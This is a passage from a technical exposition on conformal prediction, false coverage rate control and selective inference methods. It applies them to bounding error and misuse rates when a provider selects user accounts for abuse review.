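The proof for the full set of orderings resembles the one for JOMI, with whole orders in place of single accounts. Exchangeability makes every order of the accounts equally likely. Suppose the rule flags the last account in r of these orders. Given that it has flagged the last account, the actual order is equally likely to be any of the r. The reference set for the true label consists of exactly these r orders, whichever of them occurred. The current account's nonconformity is therefore like a random draw from the r values in the reference set, so the chance that its p-value is at most α is no more than α.

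With sampling, the reference set contains only some of the r orders, but a similar argument works. Randomly shuffling a history that is already in random order gives another equally random order, so the actual order and the M shuffled ones are exchangeable. Given that the rule flags the last account in the actual order, the actual order is equally likely to be any of the sampled orders that lead to a flag, so the rank argument applies to this smaller group.

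The number of reorderings affects only how informative the prediction set can be. With one reordering (M = 1), the p-value is either 1/2 or 1, so at α = 0.1 the set is always {0,1}. PEMI can exclude a label at this error level only if at least nine reorderings besides the original order preserve the flag.

This takes many reorderings when flags are rare. In the running example, the rule flags about one account in 500, and a random reordering puts a random account last, so roughly one reordering in 500 would preserve the flag. About two of 1,000 reorderings would do so, and about 200 of 100,000. But if the history has 20,000 labelled accounts, only about 40 different ones would appear last in those 200 reorderings. Extra reorderings make the p-value more precise but cannot make up for a shortage of labelled accounts that the rule would flag. Zheng and Jin suggest that this may be a fundamental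 difficulty of rare selection and not just a weakness of PEMI.

With 10,000 reorderings, two labels and 200 flagged accounts, the provider would run the rule 4 million times. At a hundredth of a second per run, that would take about 11 hours on one machine. Rules that use only features need half as many runs.

PEMI also works for weekly lists, such as when the provider picks 200 accounts from a batch of 100,000 using a threshold that depends on the order of past confirmed cases. For each account on the list, PEMI reorders that account together with the calibration set, while the other monitored accounts stay in place. The coverage guarantee then requires the same form of exchangeability as JOMI's does.

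PEMI does not require the selection rule to be symmetric, but it does require exchangeable accounts and a rule that can be rerun on reordered data. Accounts are not exchangeable if attackers gradually change their behaviour, and it may not be possible to rerun an analyst's judgement.

### Why the false coverage rate is harder to control

Selection-conditional coverage at every point in time does not guarantee a low FCR. Suppose a team reviews accounts one at a time, each with the prediction set {1}, and each reviewed account has a 10% chance of being harmless, independently of the others. The team stops for the week after its first false alarm. Each reviewed account's set has 90% coverage, even given all the decisions so far. But each week's list contains exactly one wrong set, so the share of wrong sets is high when the list is short. One week in ten, the first account is a false alarm and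 the only set on the list is wrong. The FCR, which is the average share of wrong sets, is about 26%, far above 10%.

The problem is that whether a set is wrong affects how many accounts the team reviews afterwards. Zheng and Jin prove that PEMI controls the FCR if it keeps only the reorderings that reproduce the entire sequence of past decisions and if, given the decisions so far, later decisions are independent of whether the current set is wrong. Decision-driven rules are the natural case where this independence holds. Zheng and Jin leave open the problem of controlling the FCR exactly for arbitrary order-dependent rules without making the sets overly cautious.

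More conservative methods are available. Weinstein and Ramdas, in *Online Control of the False Coverage Rate and False Sign Rate*, introduced a method called LORD-CI that treats error as a budget. The provider assigns each arriving account an error level α_t before seeing its features, and must always satisfy

sum of α_t over all accounts so far ≤ α × number of accounts selected so far.

When the provider selects an account, it calculates an ordinary prediction set at that account's error level. The left side includes accounts that the provider never selects, so the budget runs out quickly when selection is rare. If the provider selects one account in 500, the average error level can be only 0.02% at α = 0.1. This means 99.98% coverage for each set, which is as strict as the crude method for covering every group the size of the review list. Most sets would probably be {0,1}.

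LORD-CI requires decision-driven rules and a separate calibration sample. Bao and colleagues list another method, e-LOND-CI, as controlling the FCR for arbitrary rules.

A provider might care more about the share of harmless accounts on its list than about prediction sets. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) controls the FDR at every point in time for exchangeable data. Its method never withdraws a selection, but it can later select an account it first passed over. This could suit misuse review, where a team cannot undo a completed review but can still examine an account it skipped.

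### Adaptive methods: correcting errors as they occur

*Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) describes OnlineSCI, which adjusts the cutoff over time instead of comparing each account with past ones. It updates the cutoff only when the rule selects an account and a review reveals the label. If the set was wrong, the cutoff rises by γ(1 − α), which makes later sets larger. If the set was right, the cutoff falls by γα. The provider chooses the step size γ. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, an error raises the cutoff by 0.045 and a correct set lowers it by 0.005, so nine correct sets offset one error.

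This update needs labels only for the accounts that reviewers examine, so it suits misuse review better than a method that needs labels for the entire history. But it assumes that each review ends before the next selection.

OnlineSCI's first guarantee requires no exchangeability at all and holds even if attackers choose the data. For nonconformity scores between 0 and 1 and a constant step size, the actual share of wrong sets among N reviewed accounts is at most

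α + (1 + γ) / (Nγ).

With γ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the bound is 20.5% after one week of 200 reviews and about 10.2% after a year. It applies to the share that actually occurs, whereas the FCR is an average over repeated draws.

But the bound gives little information about any particular account. The sets could be wrong much more than 10% of the time in one month and much less in the next. They could also meet the target if many were uninformative {0,1} sets and a few were wrong. PEMI's guarantee applies at each time point, but it averages over possible histories and requires exchangeability.

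Humbert and colleagues also study the chance that the current set is wrong, given that the rule selected the account and given everything that happened before. This chance converges to α under three further assumptions: the account data settle into a stable pattern, selections keep occurring often enough, and the chance of error falls smoothly as the cutoff rises near its target.

This result requires steps that shrink as reviews accumulate, which weakens the first guarantee. With the recommended rate of decrease and a first step of 1, the bound on the share of wrong sets after N reviews is α + 2/N^(1/4). After a year of 200 reviews a week, the bound is still about 30%. A provider that expects attackers to change tactics would probably prefer a constant step, even though the cutoff would then keep moving.

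OnlineSCI can also get stuck if the provider escalates only accounts whose prediction set is {1}. A run of errors may raise the cutoff so high that every set is {0,1}. The provider then escalates nobody, no new labels arrive and the cutoff never changes again. Humbert and colleagues prove that no method can entirely avoid this while giving informative sets and bounding the error for arbitrary data. They recommend restarting the procedure with settings based on the data collected so far.

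## When an analyst chooses and the choice cannot be rerun

An analyst may pick an account because its prompts resemble a case from last spring, or because a bank has reported its owner for fraud. JOMI and PEMI require knowing what the selection rule would have done with altered data, and nobody can work that out for a choice like this. Other guarantees hold however the analyst chooses, but they are much weaker.

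### Why nobody can rerun an analyst

Zheng and Jin define a selection rule as a fixed mapping, so the same data always lead to the same decision. A computer can't apply an analyst's rule that nobody has written down, and the analyst can't realistically redo the list for every swap. The running example needs 4 million lists, which at a minute each would take over 30 years of full-time work. The analyst would also remember the real accounts, so the later lists would not be fresh decisions.

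An analyst's judgement also varies, so the same analyst might flag an account on Monday morning but dismiss it on Friday afternoon. A provider can rerun a lottery by storing its random numbers, as Jin and Ren allow, but it has no such numbers to reuse for an analyst's judgement.

The most serious problem is information missing from the recorded features. Suppose a bank's tips lead the analyst to some of the 20 harmful accounts that look ordinary. To decide whether a calibration account belongs in the reference set, the provider would need to know whether the bank would have reported that account too, and the data don't show this.

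The tip is also evidence about the label. These accounts have harm scores below 0.01, so ordinary prediction sets at α = 0.1 exclude label 1 and are wrong for every one of them. Even feature-conditional coverage would not help, because it averages over all accounts with the same features, and the tipped accounts are the harmful ones among them.

### A bound that holds for any choice

Suppose every account gets an ordinary prediction set at error level α′. A set cannot be both wrong and on the review list more often than it is wrong, so

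P(wrong | selected) = P(wrong and selected) / P(selected) ≤ α′ / P(selected).

Barber and colleagues consider this crude method for groups defined by recorded features. Their proof does not really use the features, so the same steps should work for any choice, including one based on a tip.

If the analyst always picks 200 of 100,000 accounts and the accounts are in random order, each has a 0.2% chance of being selected. Keeping the error rate on the list to at most 10% then requires α′ = 0.0002, as with the crude method.

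The same result follows from counting. At this level, we expect at most 20 wrong sets among all 100,000 accounts. Suppose the review list always has at least 200 accounts. Even if all 20 wrong sets end up on it, they make up at most 10% of the list, so the FCR is at most 10%. This holds even if the analyst knows every label and picks the wrong sets on purpose.

Such a strict level requires a large calibration set. The cutoff is finite only if

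n ≥ 1/α′ − 1 = 4,999.

With fewer than 4,999 calibration accounts, every prediction set is {0,1}. With exactly 4,999, the cutoff is the largest nonconformity score among them. There is about a 40% chance that the calibration set includes a harmless account with a harm score of 1.0, in which case every set is again {0,1}. A shorter review list raises the minimum, to 49,999 accounts for 20 reviews a week instead of 200.

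With the provider's 20,000 calibration accounts, the cutoff is about 0.99. The 50 accounts with a harm score of 1.0 get {1}, which is wrong for ten of them. About eight of the 20 harmful accounts that look ordinary get {0}, which is also wrong. If the list is the 200 highest scores, it contains only the first ten errors, an error rate of 5%. An analyst with good tips might add the other eight and bring the error rate to 9%, only slightly below the 10% bound.

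Barber and colleagues also study restricted families of groups, such as all cases within some distance of a given one. The prediction sets can then be smaller, depending on how complex the family is. This could help when an analyst always looks for clusters of similar accounts, but probably not when the analyst follows tips.

### The Benjamini–Yekutieli adjustment

Benjamini and Yekutieli also proposed a way to control the FCR, which Bao and colleagues adapt to conformal prediction. Each selected account j gets an ordinary prediction set at the error level

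α_j = α × M_j / m.

m is the number of monitored accounts, and M_j is the length of the shortest list that would still include account j if only its score changed. Under top-K selection every list has K accounts, so the level is α × K/m. In the running example this is 0.1 × 200/100,000 = 0.0002, the same as before.

Bao and colleagues prove that the adjustment keeps the FCR at or below α if the accounts are independent draws from one distribution and the selection threshold does not depend on the calibration set. But the adjustment makes the sets larger for every selected account, because it ignores how selection affects the chance of error. In the running example, it allows for errors on harmful accounts that look ordinary, although top-K selection never picks them. JOMI's sets are therefore smaller at looser error levels, such as α = 0.35.

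The provider can't calculate M_j if the analyst also decides the list's length, because the calculation requires knowing how long the list would have been with different data. If the list always has 200 accounts, the counting argument already bounds the FCR without requiring independence or knowledge of the rule. The provider needs a stricter level if the length varies.

Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2022), in *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals*, give the level for an unknown rule as

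α × K / (m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)),

where K is now the length of the list the analyst actually made. They discuss confidence intervals, but the correction should also work for conformal sets because it requires only marginal coverage at each error level. For 100,000 accounts the sum in brackets is about 12.1. A list of 200 would then need about 60,450 calibration accounts before any set could exclude a label, three times as many as the provider has.

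The sum arises because the analyst can choose the list's length. Without the correction, the sets on a list of k accounts have error level αk/m, so each extra place on the list adds at most α/m to the chance that a given account's set is wrong. In the worst case, the analyst stops at the shortest list on which that set is wrong, and this one error makes up 1/k of the list. Summing these contributions over all lengths and all m accounts gives an FCR bound of α × 12.1. At α = 0.1 the bound is 121%, which is uninformative because the FCR can never exceed 100%.

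Xu and colleagues avoid the extra factor by using intervals based on e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if a hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose the analyst chooses K of the m accounts, and each chosen account's set excludes a label only if that label's e-value is at least m/(αK). A wrong set excludes the true label, so its share of the list, 1/K, is at most α/m times the true label's e-value. The total share of wrong sets is therefore at most α/m times the sum of the true labels' e-values over all m accounts. That sum averages at most m, so the FCR is at most α, however the analyst chose.

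The same proof seems to work for prediction sets, but the provider would have to build them from e-values. The provider can convert ordinary intervals into this form, though doing so can bring back the original penalty.

For accounts that arrive one at a time, the LORD-CI method of Weinstein and Ramdas lets the analyst apply any criterion to the current account and its prediction set. It bounds the ratio of the expected number of wrong sets to the expected number of selections. But it requires decision-driven rules, which can depend on the past only through earlier selection decisions, so an analyst who learns from what earlier reviews found would break the guarantee.

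### Bounds for every list the analyst might pick

With the method in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (Goeman and Solari, 2011), an analyst can pick any list after seeing the data and then calculate an upper bound on the number of false picks. In misuse review, a false pick is a harmless account, so the bound applies directly to the misuse rate, without prediction sets.

The method is closed testing. For every possible group of accounts, it tests the hypothesis that all members are harmless. It rejects this hypothesis for a group only if the test rejects it for that group and for every larger group containing it. The upper bound on the number of harmless accounts in a list is the size of the largest group within the list for which the hypothesis is not rejected.

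*Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Goeman, Meijer and colleagues, 2016) works through a case with four hypotheses, which could be four accounts under review. Suppose the calibration set has 199 harmless accounts. Of these, 10 score at least as high as account A, 11 as high as B, 12 as high as C and 79 as high as D. Adding one to each count and dividing by 200 gives p-values of 0.055, 0.06, 0.065 and 0.4.

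For each group they use the Simes test. In a group of s accounts, it rejects "all harmless" if, for some i, the i-th smallest p-value is at most iα/s. At α = 0.1:

- For all four accounts, the third-smallest p-value is 0.065, which is below 3 × 0.1/4 = 0.075, so the test rejects.
- For any three accounts including D, the second-smallest is at most 0.065, which is below 2 × 0.1/3 ≈ 0.067. The test rejects, and it also rejects for A, B and C together.
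- For any two of A, B and C, both p-values are below 0.1, so the test rejects.
- For D and any one other account, the smaller p-value is above 0.05 and the larger is above 0.1, so the test does not reject.
- A, B and C each have a p-value below 0.1, but closed testing cannot reject for any of them alone because it does not reject for the pair with D.

| Accounts the analyst picks | Most that could be harmless | Fewest that are harmful |
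|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 2 |
| A and D | 2 | 0 |
| All four | 2 | 2 |

With 90% confidence, at least two of A, B and C are harmful, although the method can't tell which two.

All the bounds in the table hold at once with at least 90% probability. The test wrongly rejects for the group of all harmless monitored accounts at most 10% of the time. When it does not reject for that group, closed testing cannot reject for any smaller group of harmless accounts, because the full group contains it. The harmless accounts on any list form such a group, so their number can't exceed the bound. This does not depend on how the analyst chose the list, so the analyst can use tips and hunches and change the list repeatedly.

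However, tips don't improve the bound, because the p-values use only harm scores. Even if an excellent tip led the analyst to account D, adding D to the list would not raise the number of accounts shown to be harmful.

*Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2023) applies closed testing to conformal p-values. The calibration set contains only normal cases, which in misuse review would be harmless accounts. These must be exchangeable with the harmless accounts being monitored, but the harmful ones can behave in any way. The Simes test is still valid even though the p-values depend on each other through the shared calibration set. *On agnostic post hoc approaches to false positive control* (2019) describes a Bonferroni-type bound that is valid under any dependence, though it may be very loose.

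A provider that tried several classifiers and tests and reported the best bound would invalidate that bound. Magnani and colleagues avoid this problem by setting aside extra data for choosing the classifier and the test.

In the running example, the Simes version cannot rule out, at 90% confidence, that every account on every list is harmless. Goeman and colleagues prove that an account can contribute to the bound only if the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would select it at the same level, and at 10% that procedure selects no accounts here. At 60% confidence, the Simes version shows only that at least 13 of the 200 highest-scoring accounts are harmful, although we expect about 130. Magnani and colleagues note that the Simes test works best when signals are rare and strong, but the smallest possible p-value here, about one in 20,000, is not very strong evidence among 100,000 accounts.

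A bound for one threshold, fixed in advance, is much more useful here. With 90% confidence, the simulation approach of Song and colleagues put at most about 103 harmless accounts on a list of 200, which leaves at least about 97 harmful ones. If an analyst picks any 150 of the 200, at least about 47 of those are harmful, because the pick leaves out only 50 accounts. Picking additional accounts from outside the 200 does not raise this minimum.

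Song and colleagues also used 30,060 drug–target pairs to simulate an analyst who starts with an FDR limit of 5% and raises it five percentage points at a time until the list holds at least 5% of the test cases. The true share of false selections was higher than the final limit but stayed below their bound for all thresholds. In another test, that bound held at every threshold in 92 of 100 runs, against a target of 90%.

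### Practical ways round the problem

A provider can also change how analysts work. Most of what follows is inference from the published theorems and the counting argument, and no one has proved it for human analysts.

If the analyst follows a written rule exactly, JOMI's guarantee applies in full, or PEMI's if the rule depends on the order of past cases. The provider also has to log every input for the calibration accounts. A bank's tip can count as a feature if the bank could just as easily have reported a calibration account and the provider would have recorded that tip in the same way. If staff collect tips only about monitored accounts, those accounts are not exchangeable with the calibration accounts.

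Analysts will probably still override the rule sometimes. Suppose the written rule picks 200 accounts and the FCR is at most 10%, so we expect at most 20 wrong sets. If the analyst replaces ten of the accounts, all ten new sets could be wrong, and the bound rises to 30/200, or 15%. If the provider gives the new accounts the set {0,1}, these sets add no errors and the bound stays at 10%.

The provider could take the 400 accounts with the highest harm scores, calculate JOMI sets for them at α = 0.05, and let the analyst pick 200 of the accounts. We expect at most 20 of the 400 sets to be wrong, so even if the analyst picks every account with a wrong set, the FCR for the analyst's list is at most 20/200, or 10%.

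This needs labels for only the 80 or so calibration accounts that score high enough, instead of all 20,000. It also lowers the cutoff from about 0.99 to 0.7, because harmful accounts that look ordinary rarely reach the list of 400. An account with a harm score of 0.8 would get {1} instead of {0,1}. But the analyst could not act on a tip about an account outside the 400.

An FDR guarantee for a list does not extend to a subset that an analyst picks from it. Goeman and Solari point out that the subset's FDR can exceed the limit. In the running example, conformal selection with q = 0.4 returns 200 accounts, about 70 of them harmless. An analyst who concentrates on malware might pick 50 of them, including 40 that belong to security researchers.

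Suppose the analyst picks 180 accounts and a lottery adds 20 from the rest. Ordinary prediction sets at α = 0.1 remain valid for the 20 with almost no loss, because the accounts the analyst passed over make up 99.82% of the total and their error rate is therefore at most 0.1/0.9982, or 10.02%. The lottery does not improve coverage among the analyst's 180 accounts. It is probably most useful as a random audit for estimating a rate.

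A provider could train a model on past decisions to predict which accounts the analyst would pick. If the provider uses the model instead of the analyst to choose accounts for review, the selection rule is fixed and JOMI's guarantee holds, even if the model imitates the analyst badly. The training data must be separate from the calibration set.

If the analyst makes the list and the model is used only for the reruns, the guarantee fails, because the proof requires the same procedure for both. High agreement between the two is not enough, since a model that never flags anyone matches the analyst's decisions on 99.8% of accounts.

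A provider could instead have the model and the analyst each pick 200 accounts. Accounts on both lists keep the JOMI sets calculated for the model's list, and the analyst's other picks get {0,1}, which is never wrong because it contains both labels. Every wrong set on the analyst's list is then also on the model's list, so we expect at most 20 wrong sets and the FCR is at most 10% for any analyst. If the two lists share 150 accounts, the sets for the analyst's other 50 don't narrow down the label. These 50 would probably include most of the accounts that came from tips.

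## From prediction sets to a misuse rate

A prediction set narrows down the label of a single account. With selection-conditional coverage, these sets can bound the misuse rate among all the accounts chosen for review, but the bounds are usually loose. A provider that has labelled a random sample of accounts can often get a tighter bound by counting the harmful ones that score above the cutoff for review.

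### What the sets imply about the rate

Suppose a method has selection-conditional coverage of at least 1 − α. A reviewed account with the set {1} is harmful unless its set is wrong, and a reviewed account's set is wrong with probability at most α. Therefore

P(Y_j = 1 | j ∈ S) ≥ P(C_j = {1} | j ∈ S) − α.

Similarly, a harmful account has label 1 in its set unless the set is wrong, so

P(Y_j = 1 | j ∈ S) ≤ P(1 ∈ C_j | j ∈ S) + α.

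Suppose a list of 200 reviewed accounts at α = 0.1 has 120 sets {1}, 70 sets {0,1} and 10 sets {0}, and we treat these shares as the probabilities for now. The set {1} makes up 60% of the list, so the misuse rate is at least 60% − 10% = 50%. Label 1 appears in 190 sets, or 95%, so the upper bound is 95% + 10% = 105%, which is no better than the trivial bound of 100%.

Both extremes are possible. If 20 of the accounts with {1} are harmless, and so are all the accounts with {0,1} or {0}, then 100 accounts are harmful and 20 sets are wrong. If all 200 accounts are harmful, only the ten {0} sets are wrong.

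Before capping at 100%, the distance between the bounds is the share of {0,1} sets plus 2α, or 55 percentage points here. A smaller α reduces the 2α term but tends to produce more {0,1} sets.

In the running example at α = 0.1, JOMI gives {1} to 50 accounts and {0,1} to 150. The lower bound on the misuse rate is 25% − 10% = 15%, although about 65% of the list is harmful. The bound is tighter at a much looser error level of α = 0.37, where the cutoff drops to 0.4, all 200 accounts get {1}, and the lower bound is 63%. But the provider has to fix α before seeing the sets.

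Marginal coverage is not enough for these inequalities. In a drug-discovery dataset that Jin and Ren cite, more than 30% of the prediction sets equal to {active} were wrong, although the nominal error rate was 1%.

### From an average to this week's list

The two bounds concern probabilities, but the 60% share of {1} sets comes from a single week, so it is only an estimate of the probability in the formula. The actual misuse rate on this week's list can be below 50%.

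In any particular week, we can be sure only that the number of harmful accounts is at least the number of {1} sets minus the number of wrong sets. The coverage guarantee limits wrong sets to 20 on average, but in a week with 40, there could be as few as 80 harmful accounts on the list. Such weeks can also occur in a row, because any error in the cutoff remains while the provider uses the same calibration set.

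*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the exact distribution of coverage across batches of a given size, which depends only on the error level and the number of calibration accounts. Under top-K selection, the same formula should apply to the list with the reference set in place of the calibration set, because accounts above the cutoff remain exchangeable with each other. With 40 reference accounts, α = 0.1 and no ties, the number of wrong sets among 200 averages 19.5 but exceeds 33 in about one case in ten. The provider with 120 sets {1} can therefore be 90% confident that at least 87 of the 200 accounts, or 43.5%, are harmful.

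Wrong sets tend to occur together because all the accounts share one calibration set. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023) models this as a Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour, so drawing a colour makes it more likely to be drawn again. Song and colleagues use the urn's distribution to bound the actual share of wrong sets at all error levels at once. With such a bound, a provider could choose α after seeing the sets.

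### Counting labelled accounts instead

At α = 0.37, the 63% bound depends only on the fact that 14 of the 40 calibration accounts above the cutoff are harmless. The provider can use this count directly.

If accounts are independent draws from one distribution, the labelled accounts above a fixed threshold are a random sample of the population above it. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) uses this fact in one of its proofs. The fact also holds for top-K selection if the threshold is the highest monitored score outside the top K. In the running example, 26 of the 40 labelled accounts above this score are harmful, which gives an estimated misuse rate of 65%.

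The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for the estimate is 48.3% to 79.4%, far narrower than the 15% to 100% from the prediction sets at α = 0.1. If the true rate were 48.3%, a sample of 40 would contain 26 or more harmful accounts with probability 2.5%, and if it were 79.4%, the sample would contain 26 or fewer with the same probability.

This interval is for the long-run rate. The provider can also calculate one for this week's list, because a lottery decided which 40 of the 240 accounts above the cutoff were in the calibration set. Since 26 of those 40 were harmful, the provider can be 95% confident that between 94 and 161 of the 200 reviewed accounts are harmful, or 47% to 80.5%. This second interval is slightly wider than the long-run one because the list itself varies by chance.

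*Batch Predictive Inference* (Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban, 2024) solves a more general version of this problem. Its method gives a prediction set for the mean, the median or certain other summaries of a batch of unknown outcomes. This set can be informative even when the batch is larger than the calibration set. A simpler approach divides the calibration set into batches of the same size as the new one, but 40 labelled accounts are too few for even one batch of 200.

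More labels would narrow the interval. For a margin of about five percentage points either way, the provider needs roughly 350 labelled accounts above the cutoff. It would have to score about 175,000 random accounts to find them, but would need to review only the 350.

The count is misleading if the selection rule used the same labels. Conformal selection, for example, uses a threshold chosen to have few harmless calibration accounts above it, so the misuse rate among all calibration accounts above it will tend to look too high. Counting in a separate labelled sample avoids this.

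### Auditing the list itself

A random sample of the accounts already on the list can bound the list's misuse rate under any selection rule, including an analyst's hunches. Suppose the provider draws 40 of the 200 accounts at random, gives them a full review and finds 26 harmful. With 95% confidence, between 100 and 156 accounts on the list are harmful, or 50% to 78%. The interval requires only a random draw and a full review of each account drawn, so the provider doesn't have to rerun the selection or assume that the accounts resemble last month's.

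If staff fully review all 200 accounts, they can count the harmful ones. An audit is useful when most accounts get only a quick look, or when the provider wants to act before the full reviews are finished.

Audits can also sample some accounts more heavily than others. Suppose the provider audits 20 of the 50 accounts with a harm score of 1.0 and 20 of the other 150, and finds 16 and 12 harmful ones. The raw rate is 28/40, or 70%, but it gives too much weight to the highest scores. Each audited account in the first group represents 2.5 accounts on the list, and each in the second represents 7.5. The corrected estimate is

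(16 × 2.5 + 12 × 7.5) / 200 = 65%.

In *Distribution-free binary classification*, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) prove an error bound for estimates weighted this way when the weights are known. The bound grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights, so very uneven sampling can make it much looser.

An ordinary binomial interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance, which isn't the case if an auditor keeps adding accounts until the interval looks narrow enough. Gupta and colleagues also give an interval that stays valid at every sample size, but it is much wider. With 1,000 labels and a rate of 65%, it extends about 17 percentage points either way, compared with about three for a fixed sample.

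### Where prediction sets still help

A misuse rate doesn't show which accounts on the list are harmful. A provider that has to decide about each account separately can get some guidance from prediction sets. For example, it might restrict accounts with {1} immediately and send those with {0,1} to a senior reviewer. But the coverage guarantee averages over the whole list, so the error rate among the restricted accounts can be higher than α, as with the 20% in the running example.

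Prediction sets can also describe graded harm. Suppose reviewers rate accounts from 0 (harmless) to 4 (planning violence). A set of {3,4} doesn't give the exact grade but still indicates that the case is urgent, while {0,1,2,3,4} rules out no grade. Counting labelled accounts would provide an estimate of how common each grade is on the list, but wouldn't show which accounts have it.

### Why no method can pin down one account's probability

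An account holder might reasonably ask for a range for their own chance of misuse, such as 70% to 80%. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies intervals that contain this chance for at least 90% of new cases, whatever the distribution of the data. These intervals cannot be short if no exact combination of features has positive probability, as is the case with continuous features.

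Two imaginary worlds show why. In the first, a separate coin flip decides whether each account is harmful, so every account has a 50% chance of being harmful. In the second, someone flipped a coin in advance for each possible combination of features, and every account with that combination gets the resulting label, so each account's chance of being harmful is exactly 0 or 1.

If feature combinations never repeat, data from the fixed-label world and the coin-flip world look the same, so a method must return the same intervals in both. In the fixed-label world, the interval must contain the account's actual label, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. It must therefore contain the label at least that often in the coin-flip world too, even though a short interval around 50% would be correct there.

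Barber proves that every interval with this guarantee must also cover the label itself, and calculates the minimum average length of such intervals. At α = 0.1, the minimum is 90 percentage points if every account has a 50% chance of being harmful, and 75 points if every account has an 80% chance. More data do not reduce these figures.

Using only the harm score doesn't necessarily help. Gupta and colleagues prove a similar limit for the chance of misuse given the score, if the score can take any value in some range. Temperature scaling cannot remove this limit because it changes the scores without merging any of them. It may reduce calibration error in practice, but no guarantee holds for every distribution, even with unlimited data.

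### Rates for groups of accounts

An assumption-free interval can be short if many accounts share the same value. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) finds that the limit on the number of distinct values is roughly the square of the number of labelled cases. With 40 labelled accounts above the cutoff, the limit is about 1,600. Harm scores rounded to two decimals have well under 1,600 distinct values, while full account histories have far more.

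Gupta and colleagues therefore divide scores into groups and estimate the rate in each. Choosing the boundaries so that the groups contain similar numbers of accounts avoids very small samples. Their general formula is uninformative for groups as small as those in the running example, but exact binomial intervals still work:

| Harm score | Labelled accounts | Harmful | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
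|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 27% to 73% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 44% to 97% |

The intervals would have to be wider for all three to hold at once with 95% confidence. Even so, the estimates suggest that accounts with a score of 0.6 may be riskier than those with 0.7, which the harm scores alone would not show. The provider could tell an account holder that about half of the accounts with a similar score turned out to be harmful. That figure describes the group, and the chance that the holder's own account is harmful could be quite different.

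### Limiting the damage from acting on flags

A wrongful suspension may be a minor nuisance for one customer but shut down another's business. In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) propose SCoRE, which can take such differences into account when deciding which of a model's predictions to deploy. In misuse review, deploying a prediction can mean acting on a flag, for example by suspending the account before a full review.

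Each account has a loss L_j between 0 and 1, which is the damage from acting wrongly. The loss is 0 if the account is harmful. Suppose that for harmless accounts it is 1 for a business and 0.25 for a personal customer. A_j is 1 if the provider acts on account j and 0 otherwise. SCoRE can limit either of two quantities:

- The marginal deployment risk is E[L_j × A_j]. Multiplied by the number of monitored accounts, it gives the expected total loss.
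- The selective deployment risk is the expected average loss per action, counting zero if the provider takes no action.

The method uses risk-adjusted e-values, which are non-negative numbers E_j for which the average of L_j × E_j is at most 1. A large E_j is therefore evidence that the loss L_j is small. If the provider acts only when E_j ≥ 1/α, then L_j × A_j is never more than α × L_j × E_j, so the average of L_j × A_j is at most α.

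To limit the selective risk, SCoRE finds the largest k for which at least k accounts have an e-value of m/(αk) or more, and acts on those accounts. The expected average loss over those accounts is then at most α. The proof is the one Xu, Wang and Ramdas used for intervals based on e-values, with the loss L_j in place of an error.

SCoRE calculates the e-values from the losses of calibration accounts that score above a threshold. They are valid if all accounts are exchangeable, however inaccurate the harm scores are. For the marginal risk, the recommended version reduces to a simple rule, which is to act on account j if

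(1 + total loss of calibration accounts with a harm score of at least h_j) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

In the running example, suppose businesses own two of the ten harmless calibration accounts with a score of 0.7 and five of the ten with a score of 0.3. The other harmless accounts in the table are personal.

| Accounts the provider would act on | Harmless calibration accounts | Their total loss | Estimated average loss per action |
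|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with a score of 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 150 with 0.7 or more | 12 | 4.5 | 0.18 |
| 200 with 0.6 or more | 14 | 5.0 | 0.15 |
| 300 with 0.3 or more | 24 | 11.25 | 0.20 |

With a limit of 0.16 on the selective risk, the provider can act on all 200 accounts. If every harmless account had a loss of 1, the provider could not act on any accounts at this limit. With a limit of 10 on the expected total weekly loss, the provider can act on the 50 accounts with a score of 1.0. If this limit were raised to 30, it could act on all 200.

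When every harmless account has a loss of 1, the selective risk is the false discovery rate, and a slightly modified SCoRE gives the same list as conformal selection. If the list is never empty, the expected misuse rate on it is at least 1 − α. When harmless accounts have unequal losses, a low selective risk no longer implies a high misuse rate. In the table's list of 200, the expected average loss is 0.125, yet about 35% of the accounts are harmless. A provider that reports a low weighted loss should therefore report the misuse rate separately.

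Bai and Jin also show that the harm score may not be the best way to rank accounts. To limit the total loss, a provider with plenty of data should rank accounts by expected loss divided by expected benefit, lowest first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one personal account is being used to plan violence, which would be worth 1 to prevent, and an 80% chance that another is being used to send spam, which would be worth 0.1 to prevent. Their ratios are 0.25 and about 0.63, so the first account ranks higher even though it is less likely to be harmful.

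They tested a similar loss in drug discovery, where pursuing an inactive compound wastes money and some compounds are harder to make than others. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average loss stayed within its limits. Ranking by benefit as well as loss made little difference there, but it made a larger difference in simulations.

### Limits on how far the sets understate harm

SCoRE decides which accounts to act on. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* instead adjusts the prediction sets of accounts that pass a threshold, and it requires a loss that never increases when a set gains labels. For graded harm, the loss might be the number of grades by which the true grade exceeds the highest one in the set, divided by four. An account of grade 4 with the set {1,2} would then have a loss of 0.5.

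The method first chooses a threshold for selecting accounts, then makes the prediction sets just large enough to keep the expected loss among selected accounts at or below α. In one version, the threshold depends on the calibration accounts and the new account together, so the selected accounts remain exchangeable and the guarantee is exact. This version requires the provider to recalculate the threshold for every new account.

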